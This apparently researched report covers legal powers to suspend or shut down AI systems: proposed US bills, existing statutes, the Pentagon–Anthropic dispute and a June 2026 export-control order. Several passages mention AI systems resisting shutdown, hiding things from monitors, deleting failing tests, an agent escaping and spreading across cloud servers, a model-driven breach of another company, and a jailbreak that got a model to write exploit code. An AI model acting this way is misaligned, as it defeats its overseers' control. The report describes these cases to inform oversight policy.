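This is a covered incident because the system's unintended conduct caused at least $100 million in economic damage. Ten deaths would also have been enough. The bill has three other triggers with no minimum harm: interfering with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, hiding something from a monitoring mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario". The last can be met by a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could include a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. The main protection against absurd results is that any order must be proportionate to the incident.

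The company must report to the Department of Homeland Security by 16 March, 15 days after it learned of the transfers. That is a long time if an agent is still active, but the Secretary of Homeland Security doesn't have to wait for the report. The Secretary can issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that an incident has occurred.

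Suppose an order to stop an AI system reaches the company at noon on 10 March. The company must stop the system, preserve its weights and activity records, tell users, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Officials then check compliance through an audit or inspection. The company has until noon on 12 March to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., until 9 May. The draft sets no expiry date for the order.

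If the company defies the order for ten days, the fine can reach $200 million, a third of what it earned from the system last year. The system brings in only about $1.6 million a day, so defiance makes no commercial sense. But a company that earns $20 billion a year from its system takes in about $55 million a day and could pay the maximum fine out of revenue. The maximum daily fine exceeds daily revenue only if the system earns less than about $7.3 billion a year. The bill also allows the Attorney General to file a civil lawsuit, which is probably a more serious threat to the largest developers because a judge can hold people in contempt for ignoring a court order.

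The company must also receive notice and an opportunity for a hearing before it is fined, and the Secretary must consider good-faith efforts to comply. The exception for technical defects looks too generous. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This would not excuse deliberate defiance, but a company whose kill switch failed when it tried to use it might have a month to repair it without penalty.

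### Tests and unreleased models

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill may not cover such a breach. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The breach began inside an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability, as Broadband Breakfast points out.

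The Department of Homeland Security could reasonably reply that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an outside company's servers were not part of OpenAI's environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define, so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was a test that went wrong.

The second difficulty is that the bill covers companies that make their systems available to others, and Broadband Breakfast, citing Roll Call, describes the model in the breach as unreleased. But PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports OpenAI's account that two models caused the breach together, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. If Sol was on sale and had earned enough to fall under the bill, the government could argue that a covered system took part.

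The bill would be harder to apply to a breach by an unreleased model alone, and a developer's newest model is often its most capable and least tested. This omission is awkward for Lieu, whose office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) argues that Congress should act because advanced models are already hacking other companies without authorisation. Congress could fix the omission fairly easily by ending the testing exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test, and by covering the unreleased models of any company large enough to qualify.

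According to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the FRONTIER Act to include language on keeping models contained and the committee to take up the bill in September.

### Suspending development under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of models that are still inside the company. It would therefore cover the training runs that the Kill Switch Act leaves out.

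Most of the bill concerns what developers must do before any emergency. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of requirements. Every developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks by the time it releases the model, and must tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also follow a published safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must retain an independent verification organisation, a private inspector with access to its unredacted records at any time.

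The bill requires inspectors, rather than developers, to hold a federal licence. An inspector can lose its licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the fault and the developer ignored its advice. This gives inspectors a strong reason to be strict. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard is very difficult to apply, because an inspector might have to compare faster drug discovery with a small chance that somebody uses the model to make a biological weapon, and inspectors have no agreed method for doing that.

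The Secretary can use the emergency power without an inspector or a prior incident, but must find an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The $120 million payments failure in the earlier example would not be enough by itself. But if it suggested that the same system might soon cause a far larger theft, the Secretary could act before that happened. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security has to wait for an incident.

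That example also shows how the two coverage tests compare. At $2 an hour for an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, $150 million buys 75 million chip-hours. If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is just over 10^26, so the system would barely qualify as a frontier model. The Commerce Department can raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but cannot lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that might keep expanding its reach, but the bill would not cover dangerous models if developers learned to build them with less computing.

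The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to correct the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent. A developer that receives a provisional order on 1 June, for example, has until 11 June to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. The decision is due within 30 days of the request, and the order lapses by 16 July unless a final order replaces it. Until there is a final order, no court may suspend the provisional one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time. A company would get to court sooner under the Kill Switch Act, but the FRONTIER Act does more to prevent an order from staying in force indefinitely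 because nobody reviews it.

The bill would also restrain the government. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's procedure. A developer could sue over an order issued on those grounds that bypassed it.

The bill's most contentious provision, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers about risk disclosure, independent audits and incident reports. According to Trahan's summary, it is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Her 19 November outline of a rewrite would leave stricter state laws in place and override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits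 when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Rep. Jay Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. His office promoted the original bill as offering "a single, clear national standard", but under the rewrite a developer would have to follow the strictest state's rules as well as the federal ones.

### Permission before release

Jayapal's framework is much closer to true licensing. Congress would decide whether a company valued at $1 billion or more may work in AI, while a new federal authority would grant charters to smaller companies. All of them would have to seek approval again every ten years. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would also have to demonstrate the system's safety in an isolated government testing facility.

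Much of the framework addresses worries about concentrated power and has little to do with catastrophic risk. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. They would need union and public-interest representatives on their boards, and they could not take part in search or social media. These rules would break up existing businesses, such as Amazon's combination of cloud computing and its own AI models, so the proposal would probably lose votes from people who would support safety testing alone.

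Giving Congress the decision on large companies seems a mistake. Legislators have no special ability to judge an AI developer, and a renewal vote would invite them to demand favours from it. For example, Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816, and its renewal became a partisan fight that ended with President Andrew Jackson's veto in 1832. National banks now get their charters from a specialist regulator, an approach Jayapal would use only for small companies.

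ControlAI's plan would require different licences for different activities. Besides the training licence for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, there would be a compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, roughly the capacity of a hundred H100 chips. Operators of these data centres would have to know who their customers are and track their chips. Companies that extend a licensed model's capabilities for a new use would need an application licence.

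The training threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and outside estimates suggest GPT-4 exceeded it in 2023. The application licence could also affect start-ups that never train a frontier model. A low threshold makes evasion harder and catches dangerous models earlier, but it also means the regulator must process many more licence applications for harmless models. If the regulator took six months over each, the licence would work as a partial pause, even if nobody intended one.

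### A national ban and an international one

Sanders and Casar would permanently ban some AI systems. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the system must exceed human cognitive ability.

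The ban may already cover products on sale if a system only has to match an ordinary adult on many written tasks, but it may cover nothing yet if the system has to outdo the best experts at nearly everything. A second part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, an ability that nobody can safely test in full. The definition needs to be clearer, because people could go to prison for 20 years for breaking the law.

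The bill would also pause other advanced development until a new federal department has safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. The summary gives no end date for the pause, so its length would depend on the officials writing the rules. They could take years if the administration disliked the technology, or quickly write weak rules if it disliked the law.

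Some people inside the industry support the ban. The Los Angeles Times quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is an existential catastrophe. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, also argues that the bill holds companies to their own past promises to stop or pause if their systems advanced faster than their safeguards. That is a fair criticism of the companies, though promising to pause under certain conditions is a much weaker commitment than accepting a permanent ban.

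In March, Sanders had introduced a cruder bill that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safety legislation (U.S. Congress, 2026). Inspectors can see a building site far more easily than a training run, but developers could keep training in the data centres they already have.

The Sanders-Casar bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. MIRI has drafted one such agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations. The treaty would allow a new model trained with that much computation, with monitoring, but forbid one trained with as much as GPT-4. People could keep using existing models.

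The United States and China would not trust each other to comply, so much of the draft concerns verification. Governments would track AI chips from the factory and move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into registered facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Keeping unregistered clusters this small would make a large secret run slow, unless somebody linked many of them together. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the ban at 10^24 operations, but only about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold.

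Without limits on research, the draft's limits on computing would become less effective every year as researchers found ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the most troubling part of the draft because policing it means watching scientists. Unlike chips, which inspectors can count, a training method may exist only in a notebook or somebody's head. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

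### Who would have to carry out an order

The published texts of the two bipartisan House bills give the government no express power to block addresses, remove domain names or disconnect networks. The Kill Switch Act relies on the developer to carry out each order, even one that concerns a single dangerous account.

The FRONTIER Act reaches somewhat further. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the suspended activity. A cloud company that knowingly kept renting out chips for a suspended training run could be covered and fined itself. A content delivery network that kept serving the suspended model could be too, though this is less certain. An internet provider that only carried the traffic would have a good argument that it was neither acting in concert nor participating.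 The clause could be most useful against a foreign developer that ignored the U.S. government but rented American computers.

These orders would also apply to modified versions of the suspended model and to new models trained largely on its outputs. This would stop a developer from evading an order by renaming a slightly altered copy. It would do little about people unconnected with the developer who downloaded the weights before the order.

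The Sanders-Casar bill comes closest to using the internet for enforcement. Tom's Guide reports that the new department could order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet, changed or disabled. The sponsors' summary mentions supervising the destruction of superintelligence but not disconnection. The reported power could still depend on operators obeying the order, because an operator can disconnect its own system by changing its equipment in the data centre, which is much simpler than making every outside network block it.

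Jayapal's proposal would require companies to maintain shutdown controls that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order. It doesn't specify whether inspectors could operate the controls themselves or would have to tell an employee to do so. Under ControlAI's compute licence, if a company refused to stop, the regulator could turn to the data centre it uses, which can switch off the company's machines. MIRI's proposed agreement relies on governments controlling the chips. If a country defied the agreement, the others could escalate as far as disabling its data centres, which could start a war.

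### Prospects after the elections

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

Lieu wants to avoid that. He told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that the Kill Switch Act could pass in the weeks before the new Congress. House Democrats have since elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders in September to speed up AI oversight bills. But the Kill Switch Act looks unlikely to pass this year, because it was in committee in late November and Republicans remain in control until January.

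The bill has a better chance in 2027. Moran, its Republican sponsor, will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen House members. The bill is short and avoids the dispute over state laws, which Trahan and Obernolte have yet to resolve in theirs. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and says he would reject federal standards that prevented states from going further. Democrats will have to decide which committees will handle AI legislation. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

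Democrats can pass a bill through the House without Republican help. In the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Trump, who rejected September's calls for regulation, could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. A narrow shutdown bill with Republican sponsors might get that many Republican votes after another serious incident. Jayapal's charters and the Sanders-Casar ban have almost no chance of becoming law while Trump is president.

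## Powers governments already have

None of these bills is law. A president who wanted to stop an AI developer now would have to use statutes Congress wrote for other purposes, such as wartime production or foreign sanctions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys eleven groups of them and concludes that together they could not create a full licensing system, although several could provide part of one. The institute wrote it while President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI was in force. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the powers in the table do not depend on it.

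| Power | Trigger | What it could stop | Weakest legal point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls (Export Control Reform Act) | National security or foreign policy concern | Transfers of chips or weights to foreigners | Exemption for published software |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Dealings with foreign countries or people | Exemption for information; little reach over domestic business |
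| Defense Production Act | Needs of "national defense" | Work that competes with government priorities | Doubt over whether it can stop work for safety reasons |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | Emergency for radio; war or threat of war for wires | Communications networks | No court has applied it to the internet |
| Supply-chain designation (10 U.S.C. 3252; 41 U.S.C. 4713) | Finding that a supplier is a risk | Use of a product in defence work | Dispute over what counts as a risk |
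| Court injunction (FTC Act and others) | Likely breach of a law | Whatever the judge forbids | No federal law against training a dangerous model |
| Seizure (warrants and forfeiture laws) | Probable cause | Use of the seized machines or files | Usually needs a crime |

### Exports, emergencies and production

Export controls are the quickest of these powers to use. The Commerce Department lists more than 3,000 items that companies may need a licence to export, and showing an item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The department can also impose a new licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022 over chip sales to China and Russia. The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline was an export-control directive. A company has unusually little room to fight such an order because Congress exempted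 export controls from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency's decision, so the company has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute.

These export controls suit closed models better than open ones. They generally exempt software published without restrictions, so officials would struggle to stop a developer from posting its weights online. The controls are also hard to apply when a foreign customer uses a chatbot, because the weights never leave the company's servers. A company needs no export licence to train a model in Texas and sell it to Americans, although the rule on foreign nationals could keep many of its own researchers from working on it.

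The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. A president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, and can then prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or person. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a president could make foreign companies meet safety conditions before selling AI in the United States, or make American companies pass safety evaluations before selling it abroad. The first option has a close precedent from 2024, when the Commerce Department used rules based on IEEPA to ban sales of software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company.

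But IEEPA doesn't cover personal communications or "informational materials". Federal judges relied on those exemptions in 2020 to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, and nobody knows whether they also protect model weights. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the power IEEPA gives the president to regulate imports does not include tariffs, so judges may well resist other broad readings of the act. It would also be hard to use against an American developer with American customers, because it is meant for foreign threats.

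The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to prioritize certain contracts and "allocate" materials, services and facilities. The institute describes two ways to use these powers as a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its safety conditions, or it could order other companies to do different work before developing frontier models. The institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used the act to increase production of masks and ventilators.

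Critics of Biden's AI order, which used the act to make developers report safety-test results, objected that the act is about production, not restriction. The institute thinks that objection is legally dubious. It was weak against a reporting rule, but it would be stronger against an order to stop AI development for safety reasons. During the Korean War the government used the act to ban some activities, including the manufacture of colour televisions, but it did so to save materials for defence. Congress must also renew the act periodically. The 2019 renewal ran to September 2025, so an order now would have to rest on a later extension.

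The act may be more useful to companies that want to slow down together. Section 708 gives them a defence against antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved, and the institute thinks these could set a pace for increasing the size of training runs. This would remove one of the legal difficulties in Amodei's plan, but only if Trump approved the agreement.

### Section 706

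Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, usually cited by lawyers as 47 U.S.C. 606, is the closest American law comes to a power to turn off the internet. It contains separate powers over radio and wires, which differ in important ways.

The radio power, in section 606(c), has the lower threshold. The president must first proclaim a war, a threat of war, a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency", or a need to preserve American neutrality. If he considers it necessary for national security or defence, he may suspend or change the federal rules for radio equipment, close any radio station and remove its equipment, or have a government department take over the station. The act defines radio communication broadly enough to cover mobile phone masts and satellite links.

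The wire power, in section 606(d), allows much the same things but only after the president proclaims a war or threat of war involving the United States. An ordinary national emergency isn't enough, but the president decides whether a threat of war exists. The power ends at most six months after the war or threat does. The section lets Congress end it sooner by a resolution that the president doesn't sign, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot use such resolutions to override the executive, so this check probably has no legal force.

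President Franklin Roosevelt invoked section 606 in December 1941 to give a wartime board control over private radio stations, and Congress added the power over wire communications a few weeks later. The Institute for Law & AI writes that presidents have never used section 606(c), which is right about computers but not about radio. In 2006 the federal government agreed with mobile carriers on a procedure for shutting down service in an emergency, such as when someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. The government has kept most of it secret, and in 2015 a federal appeals court largely accepted its reasons.

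Whether section 606(d) reaches the internet depends mainly on how a court would read the act's old definition of wire communication. The definition covers sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by "wire, cable, or other like connection", and the facilities and services incidental to sending them. Fibre-optic cables and routers fit this easily. The opposing argument is that Congress was thinking of telegraph and telephone companies, and that the Supreme Court now expects clear authorisation before the executive claims a power of vast economic importance. Congress also declared in 1996 that it wanted the internet to remain largely free of regulation. A court would probably accept that the president can close a cable during a real war, but it would be more sceptical if he closed the whole network over a vaguely described threat.

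The computers that run an AI model are harder to fit into the statute, because working out an answer is not incidental to sending it. The president would have a better case for closing a data centre's connections than for switching off its chips. The institute points to another possible route, since section 606(c) also covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Almost every computer emits some radiation, but Congress added those words in 1951 because it worried that enemy bombers could navigate by American signals, and servers are not used to navigate aircraft.

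Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and spreads through several American cloud companies. If the president declares a national emergency, he can close mobile networks and satellite links under Section 706. That would cut off millions of phones but leave the fibre between the data centres working. To close the fibre, he would have to proclaim a threat of war, and if no foreign state were behind the agent, it would be hard to say whom the war would be against. Section 706 would be easier to use if a foreign government had launched the agent as an attack.

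The statute's penalties are also slight. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a $5,000 fine, which would hardly matter to a large company even if general sentencing law raised it. Individuals can go to prison for up to a year, or up to 20 years if they meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

### The "internet kill switch" bill

In June 2010, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and require the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telephone networks, to carry out emergency measures. The measures would have had to be the least disruptive feasible, and they would have lapsed after 30 days unless the government renewed them.

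Opponents called this an internet kill switch. They thought the bill was too vague about which systems it covered and what the government could order. Lieberman made matters worse by telling CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that America needed to be able to do the same.

The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the president a broader and cruder power, and that their bill would in practice replace it with a narrower one. They were right that the power over wire communications was broader. But the bill would not have repealed section 706, and it would have allowed emergency orders without any threat of war. In 2011, after Egypt's government cut off the country's internet, the senators introduced a new version which stated that no federal official had authority to shut down the internet. Neither bill passed. A bipartisan attempt in 2020 to repeal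 the main powers in section 706 also failed.

### Injunctions and seizures

A federal judge can order a company to stop almost anything, but somebody must first show that the company is probably breaking a law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue over "unfair" practices, meaning those likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the FTC could argue that releasing a model without proper safety work is unfair. In several earlier settlements, companies agreed to delete models they had developed with illegally collected data, but these settlements don't establish that the FTC could make an unwilling developer delete a model. Proving that a model is too dangerous is also harder than proving that somebody collected data illegally.

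An injunction has an advantage over most of the other powers because it binds anyone who knows about it and actively helps the company disobey it, which could include a cloud provider. The FRONTIER Act's language about people acting "in concert or participation" closely follows this rule.

Prosecutors can seize computers and domain names with a judge's approval, but they need probable cause, usually of a crime. Hacking offences generally require intent, so a developer whose agent attacks another company by accident may not have committed one.

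Warrants could be more useful against the agent itself. Since 2016, a single federal judge has been able to let investigators remotely enter hijacked computers spread across five or more judicial districts. In 2021 the FBI used such a warrant to delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned email servers, often before their owners knew about it. Investigators might remove a rogue agent's software the same way, but they would have to find the machines first, and an American warrant gives them no authority over computers abroad.

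### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supply-chain designation keeps a supplier out of government systems. It can't stop a company from training models or selling them to the public, but it can lose the company a lot of business. The Pentagon used two laws that allow such designations against Anthropic in March 2026. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, from a 2018 procurement law, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product.

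The contract dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

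Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, that surveillance law had not anticipated AI, and that the government was punishing it for saying so. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon held that a supplier must not have a veto over lawful military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over how its product is used.

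Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because section 4713 sends such cases directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a hearing and exceeded its authority under section 3252. The law firm Jones Walker notes that each of these grounds would have been enough by itself.

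Lin relied heavily on the government's own conduct. The Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models. Hegseth had also threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he called it a danger, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company afterwards. Lin still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

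The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's section 4713 designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive because the words around it do, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

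The courts disagree less about the statutes than the results suggest. The Washington majority accepted that Anthropic had no hostile motive, but held that section 4713, unlike section 3252, doesn't require one. The courts disagree mainly about why the government acted. Judge Lin found that it was because Anthropic had criticised the government, while the majority found that it was because negotiations had failed.

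The majority reads "manipulate" very broadly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider would be a supply-chain risk if it threatened to cut off a government customer that hadn't paid. Nearly every software company can change or withdraw its product, so officials could use this reading to threaten most of them. Adding a shutdown control, as Lieu's bill would require, might even give the Pentagon a reason to designate a developer a supply-chain risk.

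The section 4713 designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that this one probably will, because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

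### Speech, hearings and compensation

The Constitution limits all these powers, and a president who lacks them cannot simply act anyway. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from taking over the steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it.

The First Amendment is the most uncertain limit. In the 1990s, judges struck down export rules that prevented people from publishing encryption software, because computer code can be a form of speech. But the leading appeals decision never became binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed the rules. The Institute for Law & AI thinks restrictions on weights may be easier to defend, because weights control what a computer does and people can't read them. That argument doesn't apply to a model's answers, which people do read. Users may have a right to receive those answers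 even if the model has no right to speak.

Whether a court upheld a shutdown order would depend largely on why the government issued it. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop that customers were using for prostitution, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. Shutting down a model because its agents broke into other companies' servers looks similar. If the government shut down a model for explaining how to make a pathogen, it would be targeting the content of the model's answers, so it would need a much stronger justification. Closing a whole network would be even harder to defend, because it would silence everyone who uses it.

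Due process usually requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away something valuable, but the government can act first when the danger is urgent. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous mines immediately and hold a hearing soon afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders follow the same pattern. The Anthropic cases show that this exception depends heavily on whether a judge believes the claim of urgency. Lin saw no evidence of urgency, while the Washington majority pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute.

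The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close so that the miners would work elsewhere, and the Supreme Court decided in 1958 that it owed the owners nothing. The Court had earlier made the government pay for losses at a coal mine that it seized and ran. If judges applied these cases to AI, an order to switch off a model might cost the government nothing, while taking the weights and using them could be extremely expensive. The National Law Review cites a reported valuation of over $900 billion for Anthropic. Section 706 similarly provides for compensation when the government uses or controls a network, but not when it closes one.

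### Recall in the European Union

The European Commission has a more direct power than any American agency. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict access to the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. It does not have to wait for an emergency or an incident. It can first evaluate the model and discuss its concerns with the company, which may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

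The act uses the word "request", but a company that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the limit is $600 million, equal to 30 days of the maximum fine in the AI Kill Switch Act. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before it demands safety measures under Article 93, but the threshold for a recall is vaguer, requiring only that the step be necessary and appropriate. EU judges would also expect a recall to be proportionate, and a company can ask them to suspend the decision while they consider the case.

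The power covers only the European market. A company could comply by refusing European customers and still train the model in the United States and sell it everywhere else. A recall would not remove weights that people had already downloaded. If a foreign provider with no assets in Europe ignored the fine, Article 93 would not let the Commission order internet providers to block the model.

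## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody. The order lasted 18 days. The government's letters, the company's statements and an official's testimony to Congress document much of what happened. Accounts of the phone calls and meetings come mostly from unnamed people, many of whom had reason to favor one side.

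### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved partners could use it, to find and repair weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Because the safeguards were the main difference between the models, bypassing Fable 5's might give any customer abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

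Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported a jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic first. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report from unnamed sources that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

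Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad because of the Pentagon dispute and a more recent quarrel over who could use Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without needing the threat.

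On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model, one of them told Axios. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without giving details. The deadline is less certain than most of the timeline. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* cites a company spokesperson who told Politico there was a deadline, but the other accounts come from unnamed people close to Anthropic, and the company's statements of 12 and 30 June don't mention one.

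The written order is much better documented. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), nearly three hours after the reported deadline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any destination or make it available to any "foreign person" anywhere, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). That included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick also warned of civil and criminal penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., but the company's older models kept running.

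### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

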